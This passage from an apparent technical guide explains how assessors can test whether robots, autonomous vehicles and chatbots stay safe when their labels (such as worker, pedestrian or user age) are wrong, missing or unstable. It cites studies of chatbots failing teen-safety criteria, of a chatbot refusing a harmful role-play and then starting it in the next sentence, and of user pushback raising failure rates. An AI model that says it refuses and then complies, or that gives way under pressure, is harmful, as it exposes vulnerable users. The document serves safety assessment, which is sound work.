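For most designs, an assessor can tell on paper whether protection depends on the label by imagining that the label is wrong. But a running system may not behave as its designers intended, so the assessor can test it by forcing it to use a wrong label and measuring what happens to the person.

### What counts as passing

Let *h*(*x*, *ℓ*) be the harm that person *x* faces when the system gives them label *ℓ*, and let *L* be the agreed limit. Depending on the system, the harm might be the force of a contact, the speed of an impact or the share of replies that reviewers judge unsafe. The system passes if

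*h*(*x*, *ℓ*) ≤ *L*

for every person it is likely to meet and every label, including a missing label and one that keeps changing.

The service may still vary with the label. A robot arm may slow down earlier for a worker than for a cart, as long as it would also stop in time for a worker labelled as a cart. A chatbot may explain pregnancy differently to a child and an adult. But if it gives extreme fasting plans to anyone labelled "adult", a 15-year-old with that label probably faces more risk than the limit allows.

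A design that uses *release on evidence* can't meet this condition for every label. The assessor also has to measure how often the system accepts wrong evidence, and whoever set *L* has to decide whether that is rare enough.

### The procedure

1. List every point where a label changes what the system does, including side effects. In the Tempe crash, each new label also erased the record of where the woman had been.
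2. Choose *L* and the way to measure harm before seeing any results.
3. Force each label to be wrong, then missing, then unstable.
4. Measure the protection that the person receives each time, and compare it with *L* and with the result under the correct label.
5. Repeat the tests with people outside the design assumptions, such as a running child, someone lying down or someone writing in another language.
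6. Test the whole path from sensor or keyboard to action.

This table gives examples of the third step.

| Label | Robot arm with a camera | Vehicle | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | A worker becomes a cart | A pedestrian becomes soft debris | A 15-year-old becomes an adult |
| Missing | The camera stops reporting | The object keeps its position but loses its label | The age estimate times out |
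| Unstable | The label alternates between worker and cart | The label alternates between vehicle, bicycle and other | The account switches versions during a conversation |

A label that keeps changing can expose faults that a consistently wrong label doesn't. If Uber's software had classified the woman as a bicycle throughout, it would at least have kept her earlier positions, which it discarded whenever her label changed.

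A wrong label also has to last long enough to affect the car's driving. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes hardware faults that made driving software misclassify objects. None of these mistakes corrupted the driving commands, but only 2% lasted more than one frame, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the software mislabels a pedestrian for three seconds.

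The last step matters because a good component doesn't guarantee a safe result. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested five popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, with messages that a child might write. When the messages stated the child's age or gave it away directly, the chatbots estimated it with 93% to 99% accuracy, so they would have scored well on a test of age estimation alone. But none of them blocked the child, although the companies' policies generally barred under-13s.

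Vehicles can have the same problem. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for small perception errors that would make a simulated vehicle fail, and found some that looked harmless on the usual measures of perception.

### Noninterference and metamorphic testing

Computer security has a stricter version of this requirement, called *noninterference*. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for a machine that receives a sequence *w* of commands from its users. *P*(*w*) is the same sequence with one group's commands deleted. The group doesn't interfere with another user if that user sees the same output after *w* as after *P*(*w*), for every possible *w*. For example, if a group can't interfere with you by creating or deleting a file, you get the same answer about that file whether or not the group has created or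 deleted it.

A label test applies the definition with labels in place of the group's commands and the person's protection in place of the output. The definition then requires the protection to stay the same when the labels are deleted. It also requires wrong labels to leave the protection unchanged, because two histories that differ only in their labels become identical once the labels are deleted.

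Unlike noninterference, which requires identical outputs, the label test allows any difference that keeps harm below *L*. Noninterference also doesn't require the outputs to be good, so a vehicle that never brakes for anyone would satisfy it by treating all labels alike. Goguen and Meseguer aimed to prove their property for every sequence of commands, whereas an assessor of a chatbot can only try a sample.

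They also left out information that users can infer. This matters for chatbots, because a model can still guess a user's age from their homework even if the account lists a different age.

*Metamorphic testing* is closer to what an assessor does in practice. Software testers use it when the correct output is hard to determine. They change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compare the two outputs. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same answer for 20° and 160°, and a tester can check this without knowing either sine. Researchers found previously unknown bugs in the object detection of Baidu's Apollo by comparing its results on original and modified lidar data.

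A tester can replace the label and check that protection doesn't fall below the agreed standard, *L*. This is a metamorphic test, which checks how changing the input affects the output, so the tester doesn't need to know the ideal reply or braking point. The tester still needs *L*, because two matching results can both be bad.

### A force gauge and a child-sized dummy

ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to measure contact force and pressure for robots that may touch people, and sets requirements for the measuring device. It covers professional use in industry and services. It doesn't cover consumer or medical robots, although ISO says testers can use the methods for those where appropriate.

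Suppose a robot arm moves faster when its camera reports a cart. The assessor fixes a force gauge where the arm could pin someone's chest, then runs the arm into it with the camera forced to report "worker", "cart", nothing, and an alternating label. If the limit is 140 N and the force peaks at 90 N with "worker" but 160 N with "cart", the arm fails. An arm without a camera has no label to change, so the assessor can go straight to the tests for people the design did not account for.

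*Mobile Service Robots Crash Testing with Pedestrians* (2021) reports collisions between a standing-wheelchair robot and two crash-test dummies, one the size of an adult man and the other the size of a three-year-old. The robot hit the adult dummy in the legs and the child dummy in the legs, chest and head. The researchers estimated that a collision at 3.1 m/s carried a 50% risk of serious chest injury for the child and a 33% risk of a broken shin for the adult. Both could also suffer severe head injuries from hitting the ground, which a test with a gauge bolted to a bench can't measure.

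Crash-test dummies are useful for estimating serious injuries, but they don't show when a child would feel pain, so a robot that passes the dummy test could still hurt a child.

### Faults injected into a vehicle's perception

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) inserted faults between the software that perceives the road and the software that controls the vehicle. Their simulated vehicle had to find a gap in a line of five cars and cross an intersection without traffic lights. They ran 8,695 crossings without faults and 9,661 with them.

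| Injected fault | Odds of a collision compared with no injected fault |
| --- | --- |
| Real car missing | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view blocked | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated | 2.5 times |
| Imaginary car added | 2.2 times |
| Information delayed | 1.8 times |

A sixth fault, which changed the cars' apparent distance, had no statistically significant effect on collisions. The imaginary cars show that false alarms can cause crashes too.

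None of these faults changes only the label. Bansal and colleagues made Apollo's learned detector miss a parked car, which tests presence detection. To test the label, an assessor would keep an object's position and movement correct and change "pedestrian" to "vehicle" or "other", or remove the label. Alternating the labels every few frames would recreate the conditions in Tempe. The assessor would also need to add pedestrians, because the simulated intersection contained only cars.

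### Matched conversations with a chatbot

A simple chatbot test uses two accounts that differ only in registered age, say 15 and 25. The assessor sends both the same messages, and reviewers score the replies without knowing which account received them. Suppose that of 300 pairs of conversations, 30 fail only on the adult account, six only on the teen account and three on both. The failure rate is 11% with the adult label and 3% with the teen label. If *L* is 5%, the system doesn't adequately protect a teenager it mistakes for an adult.

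The messages should fit a teenager's situation without stating an age, so that any difference in the chatbot's replies comes from the account. A second set can state the age to test whether the chatbot protects a teenager who reveals their age.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, described earlier, partly follows this method. The testers found no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered at 13 and 17. Changing the registered age from one to the other therefore seems to remove no protection, but a 13-year-old also gets answers pitched at a 17-year-old. The testers used different prompts for accounts registered at 19, so the results can't show how much protection the teen label adds.

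*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how chatbots handled the same scenarios with and without a notice that the user was a teenager. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The notice reduced the rate at which chatbots failed the safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%.

But the notice also told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence, so the improvement may not come from knowing the user's age. A further set of conversations with the safety instructions but no age would test this. If the instructions alone produced the same improvement, a company could apply them to every user and wouldn't need the label.

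When responding to indirect signs of suicide risk, the chatbots failed 52% of the time with or without the notice. Protection in these cases didn't depend on the label, but the failure rate would exceed any reasonable limit.

Mock and colleagues also copied conversations partway through and continued each copy with a different reply from the simulated teenager. Without the notice, pushing back against a chatbot's limits raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points, an effect that an assessor would miss by scoring only the first reply.

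### How many tests are enough

If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 tests, this is 0.99%, so having no failures puts the failure rate below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simpler version, 3/*n*, to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. It works well for more than 30 cases.

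A limit of 1% may still be too high. If people approach a robot 200 times a day, a 1% failure rate means two failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The result applies only to the mix of people and faults in the tests. If 30 of the 300 tests involved children, the upper limit for children is about 10%. An assessor who wants a 1% limit for both children and adults under each type of fault (wrong, missing and unstable labels) needs 300 tests for each of the six combinations, or 1,800 in all.

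The tests must also be independent. Sending a chatbot one conversation 300 times mostly shows how it handles that conversation. If 30 children each try an age check ten times and always get the same result as on their first try, the 300 tests provide no more information than 30 would. Deliberately searching for failures helps show what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often failures happen.

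### People who try again

Testing only single attempts can make an age check look safer than it is. If a teenager's attempts are independent and each has a 3% chance of wrongful release, the chance of at least one release in ten attempts is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because the same teenager has the same face, voice and account each time. Suppose a tenth of teenagers look old enough to pass 30% of the time and the rest never pass. The average pass rate is still 3% per attempt, but after ten attempts only about 9.7% of teenagers have passed. The repeated speech test by Stewart and colleagues showed the same effect.

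The true figure can also be higher than 26%, because people learn from failed attempts. A teenager who fails a selfie check may try again with different lighting, then make-up, then an older brother's face. An assessor should therefore let the same people retry as often as the product allows and report the share who eventually get through. The company can reduce that share by limiting attempts or requiring stronger evidence after a failure.

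### What safety standards ask for

ISO 13849 covers the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, such as a robot's protective stop. By default, that stop must meet performance level d, which requires an average rate of dangerous failures below one per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years on one machine. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from component data and the system's structure, then validate the design by analysis and testing, which can include simulated faults.

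But a camera can mistake a worker for a cart without any component breaking. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation, as when it misreads an object. Developers have to evaluate known dangerous situations and look for unknown ones. They also have to set criteria for acceptable remaining risk, which an assessor can use as *L*.

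UL 4600 calls for the developer of an autonomous vehicle to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular test or pass mark. Results from tests that replace labels could support this argument, and a reviewer could reasonably ask for them if they were missing.

The nearest equivalents for chatbots are standards for age checks. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) explains that IEEE 2089.1 ranks age verification methods by level of assurance. ISO/IEC 27566-1 separates the roles of the policymaker who sets the age requirement, the provider that runs the check and the company that acts on the result. Neither standard traces a single decision from the evidence to what the user can do. A company could therefore use a highly ranked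 age check with a chatbot that ignores the result.

Stewart and colleagues found no acceptable error rate in the child-safety laws they cite, including the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires "highly effective" age checks for some content. They had to choose their own limits, and allowed at most 5% of answers to put a child's age above 13. Only three of the 12 combinations of model and recordings met that limit.

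### Signs of a false pass

Sometimes the forced label never takes effect. A chatbot may overwrite the age the assessor set, or a vehicle may correct the label before its planner uses it. The assessor should check the logs to confirm that the wrong label reached the part of the system that acts on it. Finding that the system reliably corrects the label is useful, but it doesn't show what happens when the correction fails.

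A chatbot can refuse a request and then carry it out in the same response. When Common Sense Media asked ChatGPT to role-play a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT declined in one sentence and began the scene in the next. A tester who scored only the first sentence would have recorded a pass.

A test can also happen to use a product in a way that triggers its safeguards. ChatGPT showed reminders to take a break in two single chats of more than 150 messages each, but showed none in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats, as a teenager might well do.

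A model can have an unusually low error rate because it nearly always gives the same answer. Nvidia's Nemotron model classified the speaker as over 13 for only 1.2% of short transcripts from children aged 8 to 11. But when Stewart and colleagues asked it to estimate the speakers' ages from the same transcripts, its estimates averaged 22.4 years.

Because OpenAI's gpt-audio refused every yes-or-no question about age, its error rate is 0% if a refusal counts as "child" and 100% if it counts as "adult". Neither figure measures whether it can recognise a child. Similarly, a vehicle that waited forever at the simulated intersection would never have a collision. Assessors can detect both problems by including adults in the age test and gaps that are safe to cross in the vehicle test, then reporting how often the system answers or moves.
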